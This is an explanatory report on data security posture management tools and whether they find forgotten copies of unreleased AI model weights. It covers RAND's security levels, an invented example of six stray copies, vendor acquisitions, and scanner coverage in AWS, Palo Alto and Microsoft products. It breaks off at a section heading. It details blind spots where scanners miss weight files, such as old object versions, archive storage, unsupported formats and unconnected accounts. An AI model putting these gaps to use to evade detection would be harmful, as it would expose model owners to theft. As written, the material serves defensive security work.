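# Data security posture management tools and forgotten copies of AI model weights

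## What these tools do, and how copies of model weights are forgotten

Data security posture management (DSPM) software finds where a company stores data, classifies that data and reports who can access it. Companies buy it because they lose track of their own data. A large firm may rent storage from several cloud providers under hundreds of separate accounts, and an engineer with the right permissions can copy a customer database to a new location in minutes and then forget about it. Such data is usually called "shadow data". *What is data security posture management (DSPM)?*, an introduction from the network and security company Cloudflare, includes old storage buckets, duplicated exports and developers' copies among its examples.

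These tools mostly look for personal information and secrets such as passwords. Palo Alto Networks' *Data Security Posture Management*, the documentation for one such product, describes hundreds of ready-made classifiers for personal information, regulated data such as health and payment-card records, and corporate secrets. A company that trains AI models also has to protect the models' weights, and some weight files end up in the same neglected parts of the cloud as old databases. Whether a DSPM tool would detect them there depends on how it scans and on how a program that wasn't designed to recognize weight files handles one.

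### What a copy of the weights is worth

A language model is a long calculation, and its weights are the numbers it uses. Training starts with random weights and adjusts them repeatedly until the model predicts text well. The final weights contain everything the model has learned, so anyone who loads them into a suitable program has a working copy of the model.

The standard study of how to protect model weights is *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the American research institute RAND, which drew on interviews with 32 experts from AI companies, the security industry and government. RAND focused on weights because they are the product of everything expensive about making a model: the data, the research and the computing time, which reportedly cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief avoids that expense and, according to RAND, needs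 only the model's architecture (the layout of its calculation) and computing power to run the model. The thief may be able to infer the architecture from the structure of the weights, and running the model costs an estimated less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one).

A stolen copy of a model's weights works as well as the original because it contains the same numbers. The company still has its own copy, so no missing file alerts it to the theft. The thief can use the model without the safeguards that the company runs on its own servers, such as filters, logs and the ability to close an abusive customer's account, and the company has no way to recall the stolen copy.

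None of this applies to a model whose weights are already public. RAND points out that guarding particular copies of such a model has no value. But an AI company's storage also holds many public models that its researchers have downloaded, so a tool that finds weight files still has to identify which ones are private.

### How ordinary work leaves copies behind

RAND lists "additional (less secure) copies of sensitive data" among the ways to bypass a company's main defences. It says people make some of these copies on purpose, as backups or as local copies for a research team, but the security staff either do not know about them or have not invested in protecting them. Others are kept by accident, such as files left over from training or a researcher's temporary copy that is no longer needed.

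Cloud providers rent out storage in two main forms, buckets and volumes. A bucket is a named container for files, as in Amazon's S3 service, that programs read and write over the network. A volume is a virtual disk that an engineer attaches to a rented machine, which uses it as a hard drive. Large models seldom fit comfortably into one file, so engineers usually split the weights into several files, called shards.

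Training is the first source of copies. A run can last for weeks, and machines fail, so the training program regularly saves checkpoints, which record the model's state so that the run can resume. Besides the weights, a checkpoint often contains several times as much data for the optimizer, the procedure that adjusts the weights. Most checkpoints are no longer useful when the run ends, but people hesitate to delete them in case a colleague needs one.

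Running a model also produces copies. A machine has to fetch the weights before it can use them, and the software that fetches them commonly caches them on disk so that the next start is quicker. When an engineer permanently shuts down the machine, its disk volume may remain, unattached to any machine. A backup schedule may also have taken snapshots, which are stored copies of the volume at particular moments and remain after the volume is deleted. A schedule that covers every volume will include the one holding the cache, even though nobody decided to back up a model.

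Deleting a file can still leave a copy. Many companies turn on versioning for their storage buckets to protect against mistakes. An ordinary delete command then hides the file from the normal listing but keeps the old version in storage until a person or an automatic rule permanently removes it. An engineer who deletes weight shards from such a bucket sees an empty folder and can reasonably conclude that the weights are gone.

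Copies are also forgotten in test accounts. Developers often have cloud accounts for experiments, separate from the company's main systems and with looser rules. A developer might copy a model there to see whether a compressed version still works, get an answer, and move on to another project. Anyone reading the bill is unlikely to notice the copy. Storage costs a few cents per gigabyte per month, so a copy of 140 gigabytes (GB) adds a few dollars to an invoice that may run to millions.

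RAND's evidence that forgotten or neglected copies get exposed comes from data other than model weights. Uber kept backups of databases containing user data in a less secure environment outside its production systems, and attackers got into that environment. In 2023 Microsoft accidentally exposed 38 terabytes of confidential data through an access token with wider permissions than intended. The data included backups of employees' workstations, which contained keys and passwords. These cases show how copies escape the protection given to the original, but not how often this happens with weights, and a company cannot easily count copies it has forgotten.

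### The advice to keep few copies

RAND recommends bringing all copies of the weights together on a limited number of systems with access controls and monitoring. It calls this critical because so many other protections depend on it. A company must know that a system contains the weights before it can log who reads them there, limit how fast data leaves, or require a second person's approval. RAND also warns that a company whose security is otherwise comprehensive can still lose its weights through one less secure copy.

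The advice belongs to the second of RAND's five security levels, which run from defence against amateurs (SL1) to defence against the top-priority operations of the most capable states (SL5). SL2 is meant to stop most professional but opportunistic attackers. The experts largely agreed about what SL1 and SL2 should contain but disagreed about the higher levels, so this advice is among the study's less controversial recommendations. It still rests on their judgement rather than on measured results.

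At SL2, the weights may be stored only on servers, and nobody may copy them so that they become "an arbitrary file on an arbitrary file system". RAND accepts that researchers will still make untracked copies. It asks the company either to have a mechanism that prevents prohibited copies or to search its network for them regularly. A mechanism that blocks copying does nothing about copies made before it was turned on, so a company that chooses prevention still needs at least one thorough search. RAND does not name a tool for that search in that measure.

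SL3 is stricter. Weights sit in a few centrally managed places, and only 20 people can copy them, each time with the approval of several people including a senior executive. RAND concedes that many existing ways of working, including popular software for debugging and for studying the inside of models, need full access to the weights and so break its SL3 rules. Some of its experts held that weights cannot be secure unless the number of people with authorised access falls to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or impossible. As long as the second view prevails in practice, many people will be able to leave a copy somewhere.

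Later guidance takes the same position. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a RAND follow-up about protecting research know-how, treats weights as easier to protect because a company can centralise them on secured servers, whereas know-how is spread over documents, conversations and people's heads. But a company that can centralise its weights may not have done so. *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, by Nevo, the lead author of the 2024 study, still lists additional, less secure copies among the routes of attack.

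The European Union's *Code of Practice* (2025) for general-purpose AI models comes closer to requiring a search. According to ASIS International, an association of security professionals, its measures for unreleased models include a secure internal registry of all devices and locations where model parameters are stored, and steps to prevent unauthorised copying to unmanaged devices. If a company compiles the registry by asking its teams, it will list only the copies they remember, and someone will have to search for the others. The duty to protect a model also lasts until its parameters are public or "securely deleted", and it is hard to see how a company could claim secure deletion while old versions of the files remain in a storage bucket. However, the European Commission describes the code's safety and security chapter as relevant only to the small number of providers of the most advanced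 models, and even they need not apply the security commitment to a model less capable than one that anybody can download.

The most drastic proposal is *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a preliminary draft from a non-profit task force. It would confine every system with direct access to the most sensitive weights to a "Weight Enclave", an isolated network inside a single building that runs only tested and signed code and physically limits how much data can flow out. A researcher could hardly copy weights from the enclave to a test account and forget them there. But the task force is aiming for 2028 or 2029, and an enclave would not deal with copies that left the building before it was set up.

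### A scan in five stages

Vendors describe what DSPM does in general terms. Cloudflare, for example, lists four phases: discovery, classification, risk assessment, and remediation with continuous monitoring. To follow what happens to a single file, it is better to divide a scan into five stages, with four covering discovery and classification and one covering everything after them.

1. **List the stores.** The tool asks the cloud provider for an inventory of the buckets, volumes, snapshots and databases in each account that the company has connected to it.
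2. **Gain access.** For each store on the list the tool needs permission to read the contents, the decryption key if there is one, and some practical means of opening the store.
3. **Select files.** Reading everything would take too long and cost too much, so the tool passes over some files and reads only part of others. This is sampling.
4. **Classify them.** A classifier, the part of the tool that decides what kind of file or data it is looking at, examines what the tool has read.
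5. **Report.** The tool shows its findings to the security staff, usually in order of seriousness, along with who has access to each store.

A tool can succeed at one stage and be of little help at the next. Palo Alto Networks says its product locates orphaned snapshots, shadow backups and stale assets, which is where one would expect to find forgotten weights. The claim appears under the heading of saving money on storage. A tool has to complete only the first stage to flag an old snapshot that is costing money, but it has to complete all five to identify a model inside that snapshot.

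A weight file that was there and that the tool did not report is a false negative. Recall is the share of the weight files present that the tool does report:

recall = weight files reported ÷ weight files present

Losses accumulate because a file dropped at one stage never reaches the next. If, for illustration, each of the five stages passed on 90 per cent of the weight files that reached it, recall for the whole scan would be 0.9⁵, or about 59 per cent. Security staff would see no sign of the missing 41 per cent, because a clean report looks the same whether the tool read a store and found nothing or never opened it.

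### Six forgotten copies

An invented example shows what happens to particular files at each of these stages. A company has trained a language model with 70 billion parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights) and has never published it. Each parameter takes up 2 bytes, so the weights come to 140 GB. The official copy is on a well-guarded system, but six other copies that everyone has forgotten are not.

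| Copy | What it is | Where it is | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 28 shards of 5 GB each, in the common safetensors format | A bucket | 140 GB |
| B | Older versions of those shards, kept after an engineer deleted them | The same bucket, hidden from the normal listing | 140 GB |
| C | A download cache holding the same 28 shards, with files named by hash | A volume attached to no machine | 140 GB |
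| D | A snapshot of that volume | The provider's snapshot storage | 140 GB |
| E | A training checkpoint packed into one tar archive | Archive storage, cheap and slow to read | about 980 GB |
| F | One compressed file in the GGUF format, at about 4 bits per parameter | A developer's test account | about 40 GB |

A hash is a string of characters that a program computes from a file's contents, so the names in copy C don't show what the files are. A tar archive, as in copy E, bundles many files into one.

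The size of copy E comes from what a common training method stores for each parameter. It stores the weight twice, in a 2-byte working form and a more precise 4-byte form. It also stores two running averages, at 4 bytes each, which the optimizer uses to decide on the next adjustment.

2 + 4 + 4 + 4 = 14 bytes per parameter

70 billion × 14 bytes = 980 GB

Copy F is small because its maker rounded each weight to about 4 bits. The rounded weights alone would take up 35 GB, and the rest of the copy is scaling factors and some weights kept at higher precision. Rounding slightly lowers the model's quality, but RAND estimates that 4-bit versions perform decently and advises companies to assume that a thief will take only 4 bits of each weight. Of the six copies, F is the quickest to steal and would run on the least powerful hardware.

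Recall depends on whether one counts files or copies. Copies A to D contain 28 weight files each, and E and F are one file each, which makes 114 files in all. A tool that reported everything in A to D but missed E and F would find 112 of the 114 files, a recall of 98 per cent. Counted by copies, it would find four of six, or 67 per cent. The second figure better reflects the company's exposure to theft, because a thief needs only one complete copy and both missed copies are complete.

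## The products and the acquisitions that built the market

Several kinds of vendor sell tools to companies that want to search for copies like these six. Amazon, Google and Microsoft each sell a scanning service for data in their own clouds. Start-ups, many founded in Israel around 2021, built scanners that work across several clouds and sold them as DSPM. Larger security and backup companies have since bought many of these start-ups. Nearly all of these products were first built to find personal and regulated data, and the acquisitions have done little to change that focus.

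### The cloud providers' own services

Amazon launched Macie in 2017. It reads only objects in S3 buckets and looks for personal details, card numbers, health information and credentials. Google's Sensitive Data Protection grew out of Cloud DLP, an interface that took text from a customer's program and returned a list of the sensitive items in it. DLP stands for data loss prevention, an older kind of software that tries to stop confidential data from leaving a company. In 2022 Microsoft combined a data catalogue with the compliance tools from its office software to make Purview. Companies use the compliance tools to keep records for as long as the law requires and to collect documents for lawsuits.

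The law explains much of what these services look for. Since 2018 the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation has given people the right to see the data a company holds about them and, in many cases, to have it erased. Fines can reach 4 per cent of worldwide annual turnover. A company cannot erase a customer's records if it doesn't know where they are, so it has a legal reason to pay for a search. The payment-card industry's rules give companies a similar reason to search for card numbers. The nearest thing to such a duty for model weights, the registry of storage locations in the EU's Code of Practice, applies to only a few developers.

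A customer can switch on a cloud provider's own service without giving an outside company access to its data. But each service works best in its own provider's cloud. If the invented company kept its bucket with Amazon and its test account with Google, it would probably have to run two services with two sets of rules and compare the results by hand. The start-ups offered to do all of that in one product.

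### Start-ups with a new label

The research firm Gartner included DSPM in its 2022 review of data security technologies, and several young companies sold products under that name. Polar Security, one of the earliest, started in 2021 and announced itself publicly in January 2022 with $8.5 million in funding. Calcalist's *IBM acquires Polar Security for $60 million* reports that customers used the product to see which data stores they had, what information each one held and who had access, and to spot compliance violations. These functions cover nearly every step of a DSPM scan, from the inventory to the report.

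Laminar, a competitor, covered the clouds of Amazon, Microsoft and Google. It also covered Snowflake and Google's BigQuery, according to CRN's *Rubrik To Acquire Cloud Data Security Startup Laminar*. Both are data warehouses, large databases that companies use for analysis. Scanning them is a sensible way to find customer records, which come in rows and columns, but it is very unlikely to turn up a forgotten model.

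The start-ups shared a vocabulary as well as a design. Coverage of IBM's purchase of Polar, such as Help Net Security's *IBM acquires Polar Security to address the growing shadow data problem* (2023), defined shadow data as "sensitive data not being tracked or managed". By that definition, a forgotten file is shadow data only if it is sensitive. Every tool has rules that recognise the names and addresses in a customer list, but a forgotten shard of weights qualifies only if somebody has configured the tool to recognise weights and treat them as sensitive.

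### The purchases of 2023 and 2024

The table lists the main deals by announcement date. Most of the early prices come from press reports, because the buyers seldom published them.

| Announced | Buyer | Buyer's main business | Company bought | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | IBM | Business software and services | Polar Security | About $60 million (reported) |
| August 2023 | Rubrik | Backup and recovery | Laminar | Over $100 million to $250 million (reports differ) |
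| October 2023 | Palo Alto Networks | Network and cloud security | Dig Security | About $400 million (reported) |
| March 2024 | CrowdStrike | Protection of computers and cloud systems | Flow Security | Not announced |
| June 2024 | Tenable | Finding software vulnerabilities | Eureka Security | Not announced |
| October 2024 | Netskope | Filtering employees' cloud and web traffic | Dasera | Not announced |
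| October 2024 | Proofpoint | Email security | Normalyze | Not announced |
| March 2025 | Google | Cloud provider, among much else | Wiz | $32 billion |
| October 2025 | Veeam | Backup and recovery | Securiti | $1.725 billion |
| October 2026 | Proofpoint | Email security | Varonis | $6.3 billion |

IBM made the first acquisition, buying Polar Security on May 16, 2023. SiliconANGLE's *IBM buys data security startup Polar Security in reported $60M deal* (2023) cites an earlier TechCrunch report of a price of about $60 million and mentions a rumour that the monitoring company Datadog had also been interested. The reported price was about seven times what Polar had raised 16 months earlier. IBM added Polar's technology to Guardium, its existing line of data security products.

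Rubrik signed its agreement for Laminar on August 8, 2023. SiliconANGLE's *Rubrik acquires data security startup Laminar for reported $100M+* (2023) reports that one source told TechCrunch the price was more than $100 million, while two others put it between $200 million and $250 million. Rubrik said it aimed to combine "cyber recovery" (restoring data after an attack) with "cyber posture" (reducing exposure beforehand). In its announcement, Rubrik (2023) quoted a Gartner forecast that DSPM would change how companies identify risks from data residency, privacy and security. Data residency, the country where data is stored, matters mostly because privacy law differs between countries.

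Palo Alto Networks followed with its deal for Dig Security on October 31. It announced on December 5 that the deal was complete, according to the related deals listed in PrivSource's *Rubrik Acquires Laminar to Add DSPM and Accelerate Cloud Data Security* (2023). The press reported a price of about $400 million, but an analyst at Datos Insights had estimated $280 million to $320 million before the deal closed. Palo Alto Networks wanted to add Dig's scanner to Prisma Cloud, its cloud security product, so that customers could find, classify and monitor sensitive data "across all cloud data stores" (Palo Alto Networks, 2023).

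That announcement mentioned AI more than once, warning that companies building AI applications would move more data to the cloud and spread sensitive data over more kinds of storage, including vector databases, which AI applications use to look up related text. It did not mention the model itself as something a thief might want. In 2023 that was a reasonable guess about what customers would pay for, since few had trained their own models.

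CrowdStrike bought Flow Security in March 2024 to strengthen its cloud security product. Flow specialised in following data as it moved between running applications. This approach is poorly suited to finding forgotten weights, because a copy may sit for years without moving once an engineer has finished with it, leaving no movement to detect.

Proofpoint agreed to buy Normalyze on October 29, 2024, and expected to complete the purchase the following month, according to PrivSource. Proofpoint's business is based on the idea that most breaches start with a person who clicks, sends or shares something, and Normalyze gave it a way to find the data such a person could expose. Netskope bought Dasera that October for a similar reason. It already inspected the traffic between employees and cloud services, and Dasera gave it more information about the data in that traffic, according to Cyera's *Top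 DSPM Acquisitions (2025 Updated)* (2025). Tenable bought Eureka Security in June 2024 to show customers which of their vulnerable systems held sensitive data.

Cyera's timeline also includes several smaller deals. Fortinet bought Next DLP in August 2024 to add posture management to its data protection products. Forcepoint, which already had a DSPM product, bought Getvisibility in April 2025 to add AI-led detection and response. Cyera is itself a DSPM vendor, and its timeline omits several important acquisitions, including Rubrik's purchase of Laminar.

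In the two largest deals of 2025, DSPM was only part of what the buyers got. Google agreed to pay $32 billion for Wiz, whose main product checks a customer's cloud accounts for all kinds of security weaknesses. Data scanning is one feature of that product, so the price doesn't reflect the value of finding data alone. The purchase also gave Google, a cloud provider with its own scanner, a product that scans its competitors' clouds. Veeam paid $1.725 billion for Securiti, which was closer to the original DSPM market. Securiti started with software for handling privacy requests, such as a customer's demand to have data erased, and later added DSPM and controls for AI.

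### Proofpoint's agreement to buy Varonis

On October 15, 2026, Proofpoint agreed to buy Varonis for about $6.3 billion in cash. Varonis, which dates from 2005, is much older than the DSPM start-ups. It made its name by showing companies which employees could open which files on their office servers. Employees could usually open far more files than anyone had intended. Varonis later did the same for cloud storage and adopted the DSPM label.

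Varonis's shareholders would receive $49.75 a share, 52 per cent more than the price of $32.71 on June 22, just before the first rumours of a sale (Alspach, 2026, *5 Things To Know On Proofpoint’s $6.3B Acquisition Of Varonis*). The private equity firm Thoma Bravo, which owns Proofpoint, is providing equity and debt for the deal. The companies expect to complete it in the first half of 2027, but regulators and Varonis's shareholders still have to approve it (Nordqvist, 2026, *Proofpoint agrees to buy Varonis in $6.3 billion data security deal*).

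Proofpoint's chief executive, Sumit Dhawan, told Alspach (2026), in *Proofpoint CEO Sumit Dhawan On ‘Market-Changing’ $6.3B Varonis Deal, IPO Goal*, that the purpose of the deal is to combine the two companies' products in one platform that protects data both in storage and on the move. Proofpoint's products monitor how people and AI systems handle data, and they include data loss prevention and software that looks for employees who misuse their access. Varonis's products track where data is and who has permission to use it.

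AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on a user's behalf, are the main reason the companies give for doing this now. An agent with an employee's permissions can quickly open every file the employee can, which makes the old problem of excessive permissions more urgent and Varonis more valuable. The concern here is again that AI will read sensitive data. A company worried about its weights has a different concern, but it would benefit from some of the same work. If Varonis's software shows that 400 people can read a bucket, that is useful to know whatever the bucket contains.

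The acquisition's effect on the products is harder to predict. Proofpoint already owns Normalyze, so buying Varonis will give it two DSPM scanners, and it will presumably not maintain both forever. The research firm Forrester sees the companies' products as complementary but expects difficulties in integrating them, according to ICTjournal's *Proofpoint rachète Varonis pour 6,3 milliards de dollars* (2026). A customer that tests one of the scanners on weight files in early 2027 would be wise to repeat the test after the merger, because the same brand may by then use a different scanner.

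The October 2026 list of deals in *Cybersecurity M&A Roundup* (Coker, 2026) includes no other purchase of a DSPM company. It does include an agreement by Anthropic, which has very valuable model weights of its own, to buy Opaque Systems. Opaque's technology uses hardware protections to let organisations run AI workloads on sensitive data. It protects data while a program is using it, but does not find copies that no program is using.

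### The companies that remain independent

Cyera calls itself the largest independent DSPM specialist, and it has raised the most money. *Cyera raises $400m from Goldman at an unchanged $12bn* (Dina, 2026) reports that Goldman Sachs invested $400 million in September 2026 at a valuation of $12 billion, bringing Cyera's total raised that year to $1.4 billion. That valuation is nearly twice what Proofpoint agreed to pay for Varonis. Globes' *Cyera in talks to raise funds at $20b valuation* (2026), citing The Information, reports that by the end of October Cyera was in talks to raise more at $20 billion. The smaller independents in 2025 included BigID, Sentra and Concentric AI. Varonis also remains separate until its sale closes.

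The independent specialists' products are fairly similar to those of the big firms, and both groups are moving toward tools that find data, show who can reach it and try to stop it from leaving. Cyera paid $162 million for Trail Security in October 2024 to add data loss prevention, and Concentric AI bought two companies in July 2025 partly for their controls on the use of generative AI.

Cyera argues that buyers should still prefer a specialist. It concedes that DSPM inside a larger suite is quicker to set up and means fewer vendors to manage, but considers the suite's discovery and classification basic, with possible blind spots in documents, complicated permissions and cloud applications that staff use without approval. Cyera has an obvious interest in this conclusion and gives no measurements to support it. It may be right about documents, but its argument gives little reason to prefer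 either option for finding model weights, since a specialist can be excellent at telling a contract from an invoice and still have no category for a safetensors file.

### What the buyers' older products add

Each buyer already had software running in its customers' systems, and some of that software comes closer to finding forgotten weights than the start-ups' scanners did.

Backup software from companies such as Rubrik and Veeam looks promising for finding copy D, the snapshot of the volume with the download cache, because it keeps a catalogue of the snapshots it has taken, with their dates and source disks. Even before it bought Laminar, Rubrik sold a service that searched customers' backups for personal and financial data. However, the catalogue covers only snapshots that the backup product took or manages, so copy D could easily be missing from it if an engineer made the snapshot by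 hand or the cloud provider's own scheduler made it.

Rubrik, which already covered backups, also appears to have bought Laminar to look at live data rather than snapshots. Forrester's *Rubrik Acquires Laminar* explains that backup companies had come to see security gaps in production systems, the ones a business runs on every day, as just as important as good backups. Three weeks after the purchase, Laminar (2023) announced support for Microsoft OneDrive and Google Drive, where people keep spreadsheets and presentations but rarely a 140 GB model.

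Cloud security companies are better placed to help. Products such as Wiz and Prisma Cloud look for vulnerable software on rented machines, often by reading a snapshot of a machine's disk so the customer doesn't have to install anything. A vendor that does this already has the permissions it would need to open copy C, the download cache on a detached volume. But it may never do so, because a program that works through a list of machines can miss a disk that isn't attached to any of them. Even if the program reads the disk, a search for vulnerable software can skip the large data files on it.

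Palo Alto Networks' product documentation partly supports this idea, since a tool that finds orphaned snapshots would at least show copy D as a storage cost. Commercially, weights belong among the corporate secrets that the product's classifiers cover, but a classifier that recognises confidential documents by their wording would not recognise a file of numbers. The same 2023 announcement that promises to cover "all" cloud data stores ends with a warning that unreleased features may arrive late or never, and with advice to base purchases on what is already available.

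The email security companies have the least to offer here. Proofpoint scans 2.37 trillion emails a year, so it has plenty of experience in extracting text from attachments and judging whether it is confidential. But email systems commonly refuse attachments larger than about 25 MB, and each 5 GB shard in copy A is 200 times that size, so email security software has rarely had to handle weight files. Proofpoint's behaviour monitoring could help if somebody started to upload the shards to an outside site, but by then a theft would already be under way. Of the two companies in the planned combination, Varonis has the more relevant expertise, in stored files and permissions.

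Some larger vendors, including IBM, also sell products that look for AI models. In October 2024, IBM (2024) announced Guardium AI Security, partly in response to "shadow AI", its term for models that staff use without approval. These products belong to a related category, AI security posture management. An unapproved model in use is easier to notice than an approved one that everybody has stopped using.

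The larger vendors would not have to start from nothing to add model weights to their searches. Gaining access to a customer's accounts and disks is slow and expensive, but they have already done it for many customers and could add a new file category in an ordinary software update. The difficulty is low demand. Proofpoint and Varonis expect to have more than 16,000 enterprise customers between them, all of which hold personal data about at least their own employees. Very few will have trained a model worth stealing, and those few will probably have to ask for the category or write their own rule for it.

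## Which accounts, buckets, volumes and snapshots a tool can read

DSPM vendors already have access to certain accounts and kinds of storage. Their tools will miss a copy of the weights stored anywhere else, however good the classifier is, so the first two stages of a scan, listing the stores and gaining access to them, set an upper limit on recall. Vendors describe both stages in some detail in their manuals because customers need to know which permissions to grant.

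### How a tool learns that an account exists

A program can access a cloud account only with the owner's permission. The owner usually grants it by creating a role, a named set of permissions that an outside program can take on. To connect an Amazon account to Cortex Data Security, the newer of Palo Alto Networks' two DSPM products, a customer runs a template that creates a role called CortexPlatformRole. Cortex uses this role to list what the account contains. According to Palo Alto Networks' *AWS security capabilities and deployment planning*, this inventory is compulsory for every connected account, while classifying the data is a separate capability with its own permissions. Cortex can therefore show an account as connected even if no scanner has opened a file in it.

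Macie, a tool from Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), works one Region at a time. AWS has dozens of Regions, each a group of data centres in one part of the world. According to AWS's *How automated sensitive data discovery works*, Macie lists only the buckets in the Region where someone has enabled it, and the settings for its automatic scans apply only there. Cortex scans every Region of a connected account. This difference matters to AI companies because GPUs, the chips that train and run models, are often scarce. A team that rents them wherever they are available may leave weights in a Region that the company uses for nothing else, where nobody thought to enable Macie.

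AWS lets a company group its accounts into an organization under one management account, and many tools can connect the whole group at once, so a large company doesn't have to connect hundreds of accounts by hand. Netskope's *What is DSPM?* advertises automatic detection of every account in the organization and the data stores inside. Microsoft's cloud security product, Defender for Cloud, takes up to 24 hours to connect to the member accounts, according to *Enable agentless scanning for VMs*. Macie can handle 10,000 accounts in one organization, according to AWS's *Document history for the Amazon Macie User Guide* (2025), but the administrator has to make sure Macie and its automatic scans are on for each account in each Region.

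Accounts outside the organization are harder to search. A developer may have opened one with a company credit card, or the company may have bought a start-up and never moved its accounts across. AWS's *Managing multiple Macie accounts by invitation* gives the example of a company that deliberately keeps its test accounts out of the organization and manages them by invitation. Macie's administrator invites each account and can search its buckets only after somebody there accepts. Copy F, the compressed GGUF file, is in a test account. If the developer who opened that account has left, there may be nobody to accept the invitation.

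A tool gives no warning about an account that nobody has connected to it, and its dashboard can still show complete coverage of the others. Expense claims and card statements are a better place to look for a missing account, since the provider normally bills somebody for storing data.

Administrators also switch off parts of the coverage on purpose. They can exclude up to 1,000 buckets from Macie's automatic scans, and AWS suggests excluding buckets that hold activity logs. Palo Alto Networks lets customers deselect particular services for each account, and Microsoft lets them exempt machines that carry a chosen tag. An administrator using these settings to save time and money on a privacy scan might well exclude a bucket of old checkpoints, because it is very large and contains no customer records.

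### Permissions and decryption keys

A tool needs one permission to see that a bucket exists and others to read what is in it. The bucket's own policy can also block a scanner whose role would otherwise be sufficient. Macie can then show little more than the bucket's name and the account that owns it. It gives the bucket a sensitivity score of 50 and the label "Not yet analyzed", as it does initially for every bucket with data in it, so the administrator has to open separate coverage data to tell a blocked bucket from one not yet scanned. Microsoft advises customers to check that no policy blocks Defender's connection to their buckets before they connect it to AWS.

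A scanner may also need permission to decrypt data. Amazon encrypts all new objects in S3, by default with keys that it manages itself, and these cause a scanner little trouble. A company that wants more control creates its own keys in AWS's Key Management Service and writes a policy for each key that states who may use it. Both the scanner's role and the key's policy must then allow decryption. The permissions requested in Palo Alto Networks' *Amazon Web Services (AWS) outpost permissions* cover every type of operation on keys that the scanner reaches through an AWS service such as S3, but a strict key policy can still keep the scanner out.

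With SSE-C, an older encryption method, the customer sends the key with each request and AWS does not keep it. Macie cannot read objects encrypted this way, but it counts them in a field that AWS's *totalItemsSkippedInvalidEncryption* describes. Since April 2026, AWS has disabled SSE-C by default for new buckets and for accounts that had no such objects, according to AWS's *Using server-side encryption with customer-provided keys (SSE-C)*. The method will remain mainly in older accounts that already used it, which are also a likely place for forgotten checkpoints.

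AI companies have good reason to be careful with these permissions, because any scanner that can decrypt the weights gives a thief another way to reach them. Palo Alto Networks' *Outpost fundamentals and planning* compares the two arrangements the vendor offers. The one it recommends for most customers runs the scan on the vendor's side, where the vendor has access to the actual data until deleting it after the scan. The alternative, called an outpost, runs in a dedicated customer account and sends only metadata to the vendor. The customer has to maintain the outpost and may pay more for it, but that seems worthwhile for a company with weights to protect.

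The company could also withhold the keys to its official copy from the tool, since it already knows where that copy is. But this can hide forgotten copies too, because copies often inherit the original's key. For example, a snapshot of an encrypted volume normally stays under the volume's key, so a tool without that key can't read the snapshot.

### What Macie reads in a bucket

AWS publishes clearer rules for buckets than most vendors do. According to AWS's *Supported storage classes and formats*, Macie analyses an object only if it is in a general purpose bucket, the ordinary kind, and in one of six storage classes: Standard, Intelligent-Tiering, Standard-Infrequent Access, One Zone-Infrequent Access, Glacier Instant Retrieval or Reduced Redundancy. A storage class is a combination of price, speed and durability that the customer chooses for each object. The object's file format must also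 be on AWS's supported list, which includes neither safetensors nor GGUF.

One of the storage classes that Macie leaves out is S3 Express One Zone, the fastest in S3, which AWS promotes for training models, among other uses. It keeps objects in "directory buckets", which Macie does not analyse. If a training program saves its checkpoints there for speed, Macie cannot scan them.

S3 Glacier Deep Archive is the cheapest S3 storage class, at about a dollar per terabyte per month. If copy E, the 980 GB training checkpoint, is in Deep Archive, the owner has to ask AWS to restore it before anyone can read it, which usually takes several hours and sometimes up to two days. Macie never requests a restore, so it skips the object and records it as unclassifiable.

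Copy B consists of the shards that an engineer deleted from a bucket with versioning turned on. Deleting an object from such a bucket keeps the older versions and adds a placeholder, called a delete marker, as the latest version. Macie retrieves only the latest version of each object, so it cannot analyse these shards.

Deleting an object can make its bucket look safer. When someone deletes an object in which Macie had found sensitive data, Macie removes those findings from the bucket's score, presumably even if an older version survives. A program that looks only at latest versions would probably treat a bucket containing only deleted shards as empty, and Macie labels empty buckets "Not sensitive".

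Another scanner could do better, because S3 will list old versions for any program with the right permission. Reading them requires a different permission from reading current objects, so a buyer should ask whether the vendor's role can both list and read old versions. According to Palo Alto Networks, Cortex also reports a lack of versioning as a risk. Turning versioning on is sensible, but it will create more copies like B unless the company also sets a rule that deletes old versions after a time.

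For each bucket, Macie reports the number and total size of the objects it cannot classify because of their storage class or file format. Copy A's safetensors shards would appear as 28 objects totalling 140 GB, and copy E would add 980 GB to its own bucket's total. Sorting the buckets by total size would give an administrator a useful lead, although the totals also include photographs, video and anything else that Macie cannot read.

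Other vendors cover more clouds but publish fewer rules. Palo Alto Networks' *Supported assets in Cortex Data Security* lists object storage from Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle, without separate entries for storage classes or old versions. Zscaler's *Supported Data Stores and File Types* includes buckets from Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Microsoft says that in Azure, its own cloud, Defender's search for sensitive data covers "block blobs", which are ordinary stored files. It does not list "page blobs", which can hold virtual disk images. Defender does not support storage accounts mapped to a custom web domain.

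### How a scanner reads a disk without installing software

A volume is only a long series of numbered blocks, and a machine has to interpret the blocks before anyone can see files in them. The scanner could run on the machine that already uses the volume, but many companies do not want extra software on their servers. Most tools instead make a copy and read that:

1. The scanner asks the cloud provider for a snapshot of the volume. The machine that uses the volume keeps running.
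2. If the snapshot is under a key that the scanner cannot use, the scanner has the provider make a second copy under one that it can.
3. The scanner creates a temporary volume from the snapshot.
4. It attaches the temporary volume to a short-lived machine of its own and mounts it. Mounting means that the operating system reads the file system, the index that records which blocks belong to which file.
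5. The scanner walks the file system. It goes through the folders one by one, notes the names and sizes of the files, and opens those it wants to examine.
6. It detaches and deletes the temporary volume and any snapshots it made, shuts down its machine and sends off the results.

Vendors request permissions that match these steps. Palo Alto Networks, for example, asks for permission to create a temporary volume from a snapshot, attach it to a scanning machine, detach it and delete it. It lists these permissions under agentless disk scanning, which searches for software vulnerabilities and which customers select separately from DSPM.

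Defender works in the same way. Microsoft describes how it takes snapshots of a machine's system disk and data disks, keeps them in the same region, and deletes them once it has the metadata it needs, typically within a few minutes. It looks for missing security software, vulnerable programs, malware, and passwords or keys in plain text. It probably does not read every byte. At 125 MB per second, the basic speed of a common type of AWS volume, a scanner would need about 19 minutes to read the 140 GB in copy C, the download cache:

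140,000 MB ÷ 125 MB per second = 1,120 seconds

A scanner can list the names and sizes of files much more quickly than it can read their contents. That list would be enough to check whether a disk held 28 files of 5 GB each.

### Volumes that belong to no machine

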